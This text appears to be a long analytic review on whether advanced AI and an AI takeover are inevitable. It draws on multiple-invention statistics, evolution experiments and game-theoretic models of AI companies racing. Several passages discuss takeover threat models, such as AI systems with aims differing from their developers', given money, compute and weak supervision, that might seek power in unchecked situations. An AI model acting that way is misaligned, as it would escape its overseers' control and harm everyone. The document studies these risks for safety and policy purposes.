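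Important ideas do attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) looked only at important inventions, taking about 190 dated 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found that for 105, or 55 percent, more than one person had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one or succeeded. For 72, or 38 percent, at least two people had succeeded or come close.

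The 55 percent figure depends on a generous definition of a multiple. Potter counted the transistor as one because the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, although Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have made a working one with the materials of his day. Potter also had to judge whether inventors had worked independently. He left out Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, for example, because Hancock had apparently studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's. The 38 percent figure is safer, and is still much higher than the rates for ordinary papers and patents.

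Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, goes further than Potter and writes that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. He adds that the exceptions often come from accidents or experimental errors. Clancy, too, thinks an idea is most likely to be missed when nobody can foresee that it will matter. Advanced AI is clearly different, because many companies and governments already expect it to be enormously valuable. If one laboratory closed, others would very probably carry on.

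### Inventions that nobody made

Lists of inventions include only things that somebody invented, which limits what anyone can learn from them about whether inventions are inevitable. A technology that was possible and useful but never built can't appear in Ogburn and Thomas's list or in Potter's sample. If half of all possible inventions had never occurred to anyone, both would look the same as they do now. Potter's later study with Claude, on how long inventions took to arrive, has the same limitation because it includes only those that did arrive.

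One statistical finding suggests that people miss some inventions. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, three, and so on. Kelly reports that the numbers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. He takes this to mean that inventors are largely interchangeable. But in a Poisson distribution with an average of *λ* discoverers per idea, the share of ideas with no discoverer is e^(−*λ*), which is never zero. If *λ* were 1, about 37 percent of the ideas within reach would have no discoverer, and if it were 3, about 5 percent. These values are only illustrations, and the pattern may not extend to ideas that nobody had. Still, anyone who uses the Poisson pattern to show that inventions are inevitable has to explain why it wouldn't also apply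 to ideas with no discoverer.

Simultaneous inventors also had much in common. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent system, for the same customers. Such cases show that a society can replace an individual inventor, but not what would happen if the whole society wanted something else. In the terms used earlier, the telephone may have been inevitable for Bell but not for the whole group of people who could have built one.

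More separation should therefore produce more difference, and there is some evidence that it does. The First World War cut off scientists on each side from the other side's journals and conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, compared the titles of scientific papers and found that the two camps' topics moved further apart in each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole subfields that Americans hardly studied. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague, whose compatriots had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

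Neither case shows that the two sides would have ended up with different basic technologies. Clancy notes that it is far from clear that Soviet ideas transformed American mathematics when they arrived. He concludes that the core of human knowledge is robust, but its details could have turned out differently. This fits the evidence well, though he cautions that nobody has yet checked how many of the most important Soviet results had American counterparts.

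### Drago's reply

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answered the Mechanize essay soon after it came out. His reply, *Technocalvinism*, names the essay's view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved. Drago accepts that technology is a powerful force and that inventions depend on earlier ones, but he denies that their order is fixed. He thinks people can speed up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach known as differential technological development.

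Drago's best historical example is the wheel, which the Mechanize essay lists among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. Yet people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built long, straight, paved roads. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs.

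The point about llamas is weak, because the llamas were in the Andes and the wheeled toys were in Mesoamerica. The point about wheelbarrows is better, because it shows that a society can have an idea for centuries without putting it to an obvious use. This contradicts the claim that the same problems reliably produce the same technologies. It also exposes a flaw in the comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish, since similarities between two societies are not evidence of convergence unless someone also counts the differences. The example is weaker evidence against the claim that useful technologies eventually prevail, because the Spanish brought wheeled transport and nobody knows what the Aztecs would have done with another thousand years.

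Drago also points to renewable energy. For a long time it couldn't compete with fossil fuels on price, but governments and investors funded it anyway, and it became competitive as production grew and costs fell. Barnett and colleagues could answer that they already allow for choice in fields like energy, where substitutes exist. That is fair, but solar power became a good substitute because people decided to make it one, so whether a technology has a substitute is partly up to people. It is still unclear whether anyone could do the same for AI by developing tools that assist people, or narrow systems for particular scientific problems, until they compete with autonomous agents. Drago admits he can't guarantee it. His company works on AI that represents individual users, so he has a commercial interest in this being possible, just as Mechanize has one in it being impossible.

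His most serious charge is that nobody could prove the thesis false. If people develop a technology, defenders of the thesis can say that it offered a decisive advantage, and if people don't, they can say that it offered none or that not enough time has passed. The essay does treat human cloning this way, arguing that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring much advantage and has been possible for only about a generation.

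The charge is only partly right. The claim about decisive advantages would be testable if its supporters estimated a technology's advantage before knowing whether people adopted it, and named a date by which adoption should have happened. If every country still declined a feasible technology with a large, quick advantage after that date, this would count against the claim. The essay gives neither an estimate nor a date, so no period of restraint, however long, could refute the claim as it stands.

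Mechanize's founders can consistently believe that automation is inevitable and still hire engineers, because they want it sooner and think effort can speed it up. Drago also objects that people who truly believe an outcome is inevitable have no need to work for it, and he finds it telling that Mechanize is recruiting. This objection repeats the mistake in the Idle Argument.

### More careful versions of the thesis

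The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a milder determinism in his essay *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that technology develops in a largely fixed sequence, in which the steam mill follows the hand mill because a society has to master one stage before it can reach the next. As evidence he cited simultaneous inventions, the absence of great leaps ahead of existing knowledge, and the fact that people can often foresee the next steps. He also held that machines influence how a society organises its work and classes, though he allowed that society influences technology in return by rewarding some kinds of research over others. He restricted strong determinism to the period when capitalism had freed technical change but the institutions that might guide it were still rudimentary. On this view, technology's influence on society could weaken if people built better institutions.

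In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If civilisation collapsed or research ended permanently, the capabilities would go unobtained, but the conjecture would still be true. A lasting ban on one important capability, while research continued in every other field, would be a counterexample.

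The conjecture does not specify when or in what order technologies will arrive, and it also applies to protective ones. If reliable methods for controlling advanced AI are possible, then by the same reasoning people will eventually have those too, and the risk is that the dangerous capability arrives first. This is why Bostrom favours differential technological development, although he expects people to develop nearly every possible technology eventually.

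The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that military and economic competition selects technologies, much as natural selection works on living things. This gives a mechanism for what pushes societies along, which Heilbroner's sequence and Bostrom's conjecture largely lack. If a society refuses a new weapon or a new way of organising factories, rivals that adopt it and gain a large advantage may conquer that society, outproduce it or frighten it into copying them. Over time the technology spreads, even if most people would have preferred a world without it.

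Dafoe's account can explain cases that count against the Mechanize essay. For example, Mesoamerican societies could do without carts for as long as none of their rivals had them. Choices make a visible difference in a single society over a few years, but the pattern looks much more fixed across many competing societies over centuries. On this account, determinism should be weak when competition is mild, when a technology's advantage is small or slow to appear, or when rivals can agree on limits and enforce them. These conditions make the account easier to test than the claim that the future is already written. The account is also gloomier than Mechanize's, because competition favours whatever helps a society to win, whether or not it makes people's lives better.

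### Predictions of unstoppable progress

Some people argue that advanced AI is inevitable based on growth curves rather than the history of inventions. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this reasoning to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later extended the law to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

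In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity was certain to come. The singularity is a point beyond which machines more intelligent than people transform human life. He thought nobody could yet predict the technical route and that the route was unimportant. In 1993 he named three forces driving it: accelerating progress, an "intelligence explosion" in which intelligent machines design still better ones, and people's desire to outdo their competitors.

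The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to turn this into a law of nature. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly and then leveling off. But he argued that a new technology with a steeper curve takes over each time, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He extended this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, thinks that progress as a whole is itself an S-curve and that Kurzweil is looking at its steep middle section. It is hard to tell from the data who is right, because an S-curve and an exponential are almost identical at first. When growth along the simplest S-curve has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 1 percent higher. At the halfway point the exponential is twice as high, but by then the forecast is of little use. Forecasts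 based on S-curves have also failed. In 2005, Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent, but Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at about 92 percent.

They contrast Vinge and Kurzweil, who treat the transformation as certain, with Bostrom, who in 2009 made it conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. Their history shows that people have felt sure of unstoppable acceleration on very different evidence, beginning with coal. It doesn't show that confident predictions about AI are false, since Adams could be wrong about 2025 and his successors right about some later date. The history counts less against the Mechanize essay than against Kurzweil, because a fixed direction doesn't require any particular speed.

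Fisher and Severini also argue that believing advanced AI is inevitable can help make it so. A belief in fate usually tempts people to do nothing, but companies and governments that think advanced AI is coming anyway have a strong reason to build it first, and their investment brings it closer. If it does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

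### Whether, when and in what form

Whether people will invent something, when they will invent it, and what form it will take are separate questions. Much of the argument over technological determinism comes from using evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

The record best supports the claim that a technology gets invented at all, at least when many people can foresee its value and have the means to build it. Advanced AI meets those conditions today, so one company's withdrawal would be unlikely to prevent it. The record provides much less evidence about what would happen if every capable company and government held back together.

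The timing of inventions is less certain. The hourglass came more than a thousand years after it could have. Drago argues that today's AI arrived sooner because of particular decisions, including Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer, the design behind current language models. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, but don't think it is worth doing.

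The form of an invention varies most. Kelly thinks that electric light was bound to come but that the familiar bulb with its coil of tungsten was not. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and their designs used different filaments, wires and bases. During the Second World War, six teams working in secret independently found the formula for calculating when a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. They wrote it differently and made different assumptions, and four of the teams treated it as only theoretical.

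The preconditions for a takeover largely concern the form AI takes. The history of invention may give good reason to expect machines that can carry out long plans, but it gives much less reason to expect that developers will build them with aims that differ from the developers' own, connect them to money and computers, and supervise them poorly. The Mechanize essay makes a claim about form when it predicts autonomous agents rather than tools, but it bases that claim on the economics of cleaning rooms, not on the record of invention.

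## Experiments that re-run history

The record of invention comes from a single run of history, so nobody can check which parts would happen again. Researchers in other fields have found ways to compare more than one run. Biologists have kept twelve populations of bacteria evolving side by side since 1988, sociologists have offered the same songs to separate audiences, and economists have compared countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where the assassin failed. These studies don't give the odds of an AI takeover, but they help explain why accidents change some outcomes and not others.

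### Replaying life's tape

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould set the terms of the debate in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the history of life to some point in the distant past and letting it run again. He expected every replay to produce a very different living world, and he doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. His main example was the animals of the Burgess Shale, a bed of Cambrian fossils. Only a few of those groups left descendants, and Gould thought they survived largely by luck. One of the animals, *Pikaia*, may have been an ancestor of all vertebrates, so humans might never have evolved if it had died out early.

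The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks a replay would look much more familiar, because natural selection repeatedly produces the same solutions. Blount's *Replaying Evolution* (2017) quotes his view that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Conway Morris's *Evolution* (2010) gives the example of the flagellar motor, which drives many microbes through water and evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another major group of single-celled organisms.

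A list of convergences, like a list of simultaneous inventions, leaves out the cases where nothing similar happened. The anole lizards of the Caribbean are better evidence, because biologists can compare whole islands. Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico each have short-legged anoles that live on twigs and long-legged ones that live on tree trunks and the ground. Jonathan Losos and his colleagues showed in 1998 that a twig lizard's closest relatives are usually the other lizards on its own island, so the same types must have evolved repeatedly. But day geckos, which had similar opportunities on islands in the Indian Ocean, evolved a noticeably different set of types.

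Convergence can also be partial. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) compares the woodpecker with the aye-aye, a lemur. Both dig grubs out of dead wood and eat them, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses its teeth and fingers.

### What contingency means

Gould never defined "contingency", and the philosopher John Beatty found two different ideas in his writing. Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, separates them as follows:

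- **Unpredictability:** the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.
- **Causal dependence:** the outcome depends on the starting point, so a different past would have led somewhere else.

A marble at the bottom of a bowl is contingent in neither sense. It comes to rest in the same place wherever in the bowl it is released, so its final position doesn't show where it started. A whale's body, by contrast, does show some of its history. Like fish, whales have no legs, but they still have small remnants of a pelvis because their ancestors walked.

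People who call an AI takeover inevitable treat it as an outcome that history would reach from many different starting points. If the takeover were unpredictable, they would be wrong to call it certain, but that alone would not give anyone a way to prevent it. No one can predict when a sealed bomb triggered by an atom's decay will explode, and no one can stop it either. Causal dependence is more useful because it means that the outcome depends on something earlier, which people may still be able to control.

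The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem defines contingency as sensitivity to initial conditions. An outcome is contingent to the degree that small changes at the start would alter it, and necessary to the degree that they wouldn't. Contingency in this sense doesn't require chance, so it can exist in a deterministic world. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, a Leiden thesis that draws on her work, examines whether all or most possible paths lead to where we ended up. If 95 percent of possible paths led to an AI takeover, the takeover would be close to necessary in Ben-Menahem's sense, but people could still avoid it if they were able to steer onto one of the others.

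Her chapter *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009) treats necessity as a matter of degree, and as relative to the description of the event. "A great war in Europe in the early twentieth century" may have been hard to avoid even if "a war that began in August 1914" was not. Similarly, "an AI takeover" could be harder to avoid than "a takeover in 2050 by one particular company's system".

In a blog essay also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty objects that sensitivity to initial conditions captures only part of what Gould meant. Such sensitivity means that small differences grow, wherever they come from, whereas Gould wanted to replay the tape from exactly the same point and let chance produce the differences.

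### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski designed an experiment that comes close to Gould's. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone and put each in its own flask of broth with a little glucose. Every day the laboratory team moves 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. Every 500 generations the team freezes samples. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw a population's ancestors and let them evolve again.

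For a long time, the twelve populations seemed to support Conway Morris's view. All of them became much fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly, and all evolved larger cells. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that every population also lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, and that at least three genes had changed in all twelve. The exact mutations within a gene usually differed between populations.

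In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one flask turned much cloudier than the rest. Its bacteria had started to eat citrate, the acid that makes orange juice sharp. The broth had always contained about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this inability to identify the species.

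The change might have needed only one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations in this one population might have made the change more likely. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* by replaying the population's evolution from frozen samples. If a rare mutation was enough, early and late samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate eaters.

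Blount's dissertation reports no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, though still very rarely. Some earlier change, with no obvious connection to citrate, had made the new ability possible. Genome sequencing then showed that the decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put a silent gene for bringing citrate into the cell under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present.

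Other microbiologists disputed how much this proves. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants. In some, the first working mutations appeared after as few as 12 generations. Citrate was the only food in some of the flasks. In others, the team added a little glucose or glycerol but moved the bacteria to fresh broth weekly instead of daily, so the cells had little to eat except citrate for days. Lenski's own strain evolved the ability in 63 days in broth equivalent to his. The team concluded that the trait had been rare only because of the way Lenski ran his experiment.

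Their result shows that citrate eating isn't intrinsically hard to evolve, but it doesn't explain why later cells did better than earlier ones in the replays. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, accept that none of the other eleven populations had evolved the trait after another 20 years. Both findings can be right, because the outcome depended on accidents of one population's past when transfers were daily, while the trait evolved repeatedly when they were weekly. Whether an outcome is contingent therefore depends partly on how strongly the environment favours it.

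### The same songs in separate worlds

Unlike bacteria, people watch and copy each other. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how this affects which songs succeed. They built a website, now known as the Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world, so the eight worlds were re-runs of one market.

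Social influence made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Both effects grew when the site displayed popularity more prominently. But the songs people liked most when they chose independently rarely did badly in any world, and the least liked rarely did well, while the songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability, shows how copying can have this effect. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Early draws largely determine the final share. An observer who arrives late and sees 90 percent red might conclude that red was always going to win.

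Members of the same team ran two follow-ups. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results from a pool of participants with different demographics and tastes. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants in which the researchers swapped the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular and popular ones unpopular. The false ranking became true for most songs but not for the market as a whole, partly because the best songs recovered.

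The inverted market is a small experimental example of the process Fisher and Severini describe, in which belief that advanced AI is coming helps bring it about. It also suggests a limit, since beliefs had less effect on the songs people liked most. But the songs were free to download, whereas investors who put billions into a data centre have much stronger reasons to check whether the crowd is right.

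### Assassins who missed

Neither experiment involved real political events. Researchers can't assign countries to groups, but chance sometimes does. In February 1933 Giuseppe Zangara stood on a wobbly bench in Miami and shot at president-elect Franklin Roosevelt from 25 feet away. A woman on the same bench jostled it and spoiled his aim.

Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, used such accidents to measure how much individual leaders matter. They collected assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004 and compared what followed the successes with what followed the failures. Countries where people try to kill their leaders are often already in trouble, so comparing countries with and without assassinations would be misleading. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones largely removes this problem, provided that luck decides which ones succeed.

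Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after one survived an attempt, and on average the change lasted. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. According to History News Network's *Harvard economist says assassinations have little effect in democracies*, killing a democratic leader changed little.

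The 13-point gap between successful and failed assassinations is good evidence that a few inches in the path of a bullet can alter a country's institutions. But it can't separate the effect of a death from the effect of a narrow escape. An autocrat who survives may crack down on opponents, which would widen the gap even if the successful assassinations had no effect. The gap is also an average, and in many countries the regime carried on after the leader died. The contrast with democracies suggests that individuals matter most where few institutions constrain them. If the same is true of AI companies, replacing the head of a firm would change more when that person controls the firm than when a board and regulators do.

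### Whether a takeover is a broad feature or a detail

Across many experiments with microbes, Blount, Lenski and Losos found that repeated runs are most alike in overall fitness, less alike in the traits that produce it, and least alike in the underlying mutations. Closely related populations also evolve more similarly than distantly related ones. Leading AI companies resemble closely related populations because they use similar methods and hardware and hire from the same pool of researchers, so similar results from them wouldn't show that every possible route to advanced AI would produce the same results.

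By this standard, more capable AI is a broad feature. Nearly every developer is pursuing it, just as selection favored faster growth on glucose in all twelve flasks. The aims of AI systems could be more like a detail. After 2,000 generations, Lenski's populations had improved by similar amounts on glucose, but the variation between them was a hundred times greater on maltose and lactose, sugars they had not been selected to grow on. Training may likewise produce AI systems that perform equally well on the tasks developers check but behave differently in situations nobody checked, where some might seek power and others might not.

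AI development differs from Lenski's bacterial experiment in several ways, one of which makes the danger greater. Lenski's twelve populations live in separate flasks, so when one began to eat citrate, the other eleven carried on undisturbed. A takeover by one company's AI system would affect everybody. Suppose that twelve companies each had an independent 1-in-12 chance of building a system that takes over. The chance that at least one of them built it would be 1 − (11/12)¹², or about 65 percent. A takeover would also be lasting by definition, so it might be impossible to undo an accident that people could easily have avoided.

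Bacteria can't use foresight or learn from what happens in a neighbouring flask, but a company can learn from a rival's accident, and a government can act on a warning before anything has gone wrong. Blount, Lenski and Losos also point out that natural selection has "no clear analog in human history". Military and economic competition, as Dafoe describes it, is a partial analog, but competitors can change the rules they compete under.

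The dispute over citrate suggests that whether many different histories could end in a takeover depends on what companies gain from the choices that lead to one. If they earn more by giving AI agents money, computing power and less supervision, conditions favour the dangerous outcome directly, as conditions in Van Hofwegen's experiment favoured bacteria that could use citrate, and many histories could end the same way. If those choices bring no advantage, a takeover would need a rarer series of accidents, and people would have more chances to interrupt it.

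## Models of competition: whether rivals can stop racing

A company's gain from a dangerous choice depends partly on what its rivals do. Dafoe describes in general terms how competition can spread unwanted technologies. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes this reasoning precise. It shows how companies that all fear a catastrophe might still build the AI system that causes it, and what would have to change for them to stop.

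Some heads of AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

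### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to race or to pace, where pacing means developing AI slowly enough for safety research to keep up. If both pace, each gets 4. If only one races, it wins 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the 10, so each expects 5. But if either races, a catastrophe happens with probability *p*, and then each company loses 20 instead. The numbers are only illustrative.

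| What the companies do | A company's expected payoff | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, its rival paces | 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p* | 9.4 | 7 | 1 |
| Both race | 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 5 − 25*p* | 4.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| It paces, its rival races | −20*p* | −0.4 | −2 | −6 |

Racing alone beats mutual pacing when *p* is below 0.2, because 10 − 30*p* is then greater than 4. Mutual racing is worse than mutual pacing when *p* is above 0.04, because 5 − 25*p* is then less than 4. If its rival is racing, a company does better to race as well at any *p* below 1, because 5 − 25*p* is then greater than −20*p*.

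When *p* is below 0.04, both companies race and neither regrets it. Between 0.04 and 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one company does, the other does better by racing, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both paced.

When *p* is above 0.2, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. Each company now does best by matching its rival's choice, so both pacing and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. The companies no longer have a reason to cheat, but each still has to trust the other to pace. At *p* = 0.3, a company should pace if it is at least 54 percent sure that its rival will. At *p* = 0.21, it needs to be 93 percent sure.

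### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that we should expect a company to join the race even if it faces a large risk of ruin. A catastrophe would hurt winners and losers alike, so the harm cancels out when each company compares its options, and companies race however large the catastrophe is.

In the game above, this is true only if a company's rival is already racing, because the company then faces the same loss of 20*p* whether or not it races too. If the rival is pacing, the company would create the risk by racing.

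The argument also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose each racer independently has a probability *p* of causing the catastrophe. At *p* = 0.3, the chance of catastrophe with two racers is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. If its rival is racing, a company then has an expected payoff of −7.75 if it joins and −6 if it stays out. Under this assumption, these payoffs no longer produce a stag hunt, and when *p* is above 0.2 each company does better to pace whatever its rival does. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the danger comes only from the company in front or from every company that races.

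### *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

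A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The team wins with probability 1/*n*, and if it does, the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore choose less safety when there are more teams or more enmity, and more safety when their skills differ more, because cutting safety is then less likely to decide the race.

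The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then always wins, but it sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If its lead is 0.3 and *e* is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

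Extra teams reduce the risk, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *μ* = 10 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and differences in skill are small.

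### Later results on information and the number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a team that is slightly behind may still win. Publishing capabilities then makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. The first effect is usually stronger, which greatly weakens the case for secrecy. Public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

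The finding that more rivals mean more danger has held up better. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. They also find that once the market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

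*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe during this period is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. For this comparison, he assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the total danger at a given speed, so the increase comes entirely from the labs' incentives.

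### Repeated play and verification

In all the games so far, players choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas real companies make decisions every month. Suppose the two companies at *p* = 0.1 play the same game many times, and each promises to pace until the other races and to race forever after that. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A company that breaks the deal gains 7 − 4 = 3 in that round but loses 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 in every later round. If we ignore the chance that a catastrophe ends the game, a company does at least as well by keeping the deal as long as it values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the current one. If its rival takes two rounds to notice the cheating, the required figure rises to about 82 percent.

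Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out a fuller version. Two firms can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. While the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at the lower rate *β* with its rival's. If the risk per unit of time, *λ*, is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

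- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a risk of 0.6 allows either outcome. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the same risk rules out all-out racing.

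This result greatly weakens the argument from the prisoner's dilemma. When firms start level with each other and with safety, and each can immediately see what the other does, they can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to racing. In the middle case, they may still end up racing if each expects the other to. If safety has already fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would have to give up too much while waiting for safety to catch up.

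Pacing is harder when a firm can develop models in secret before releasing them, because it can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the delay before the rival responds is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't punish anyone for speeding up.

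*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can't start again once they stop. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. But faster news can also eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that confirmation instead of stopping first.

### Liability, prizes and common rules

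Changing the payoffs can also stop a race. In the two-company game at *p* = 0.1, a charge of more than 3 on racing removes the incentive to race against a company that paces. A charge of more than 4.5 would lead a company to pace even if its rival races. Liability could work like such a charge, but only if companies pay before a catastrophe, for example for unsafe releases or smaller accidents, because there might be no court to sue them in after a takeover. Sharing the prize would also help. If a lone racer had to give its rival half of the prize of 10, it would expect only 2.5 from racing and would prefer the 4 from mutual pacing.

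In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs and Gan's figures, the threshold is 0.0075 + 0.075 = 0.0825. Labs acting under a common rule would accept the delay if it lowered the hazard by as little as 0.0025, because they would count the danger to all of them and couldn't take the prize from one another.

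| Three labs in Gan's scenario | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Prize no longer depends on speed | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

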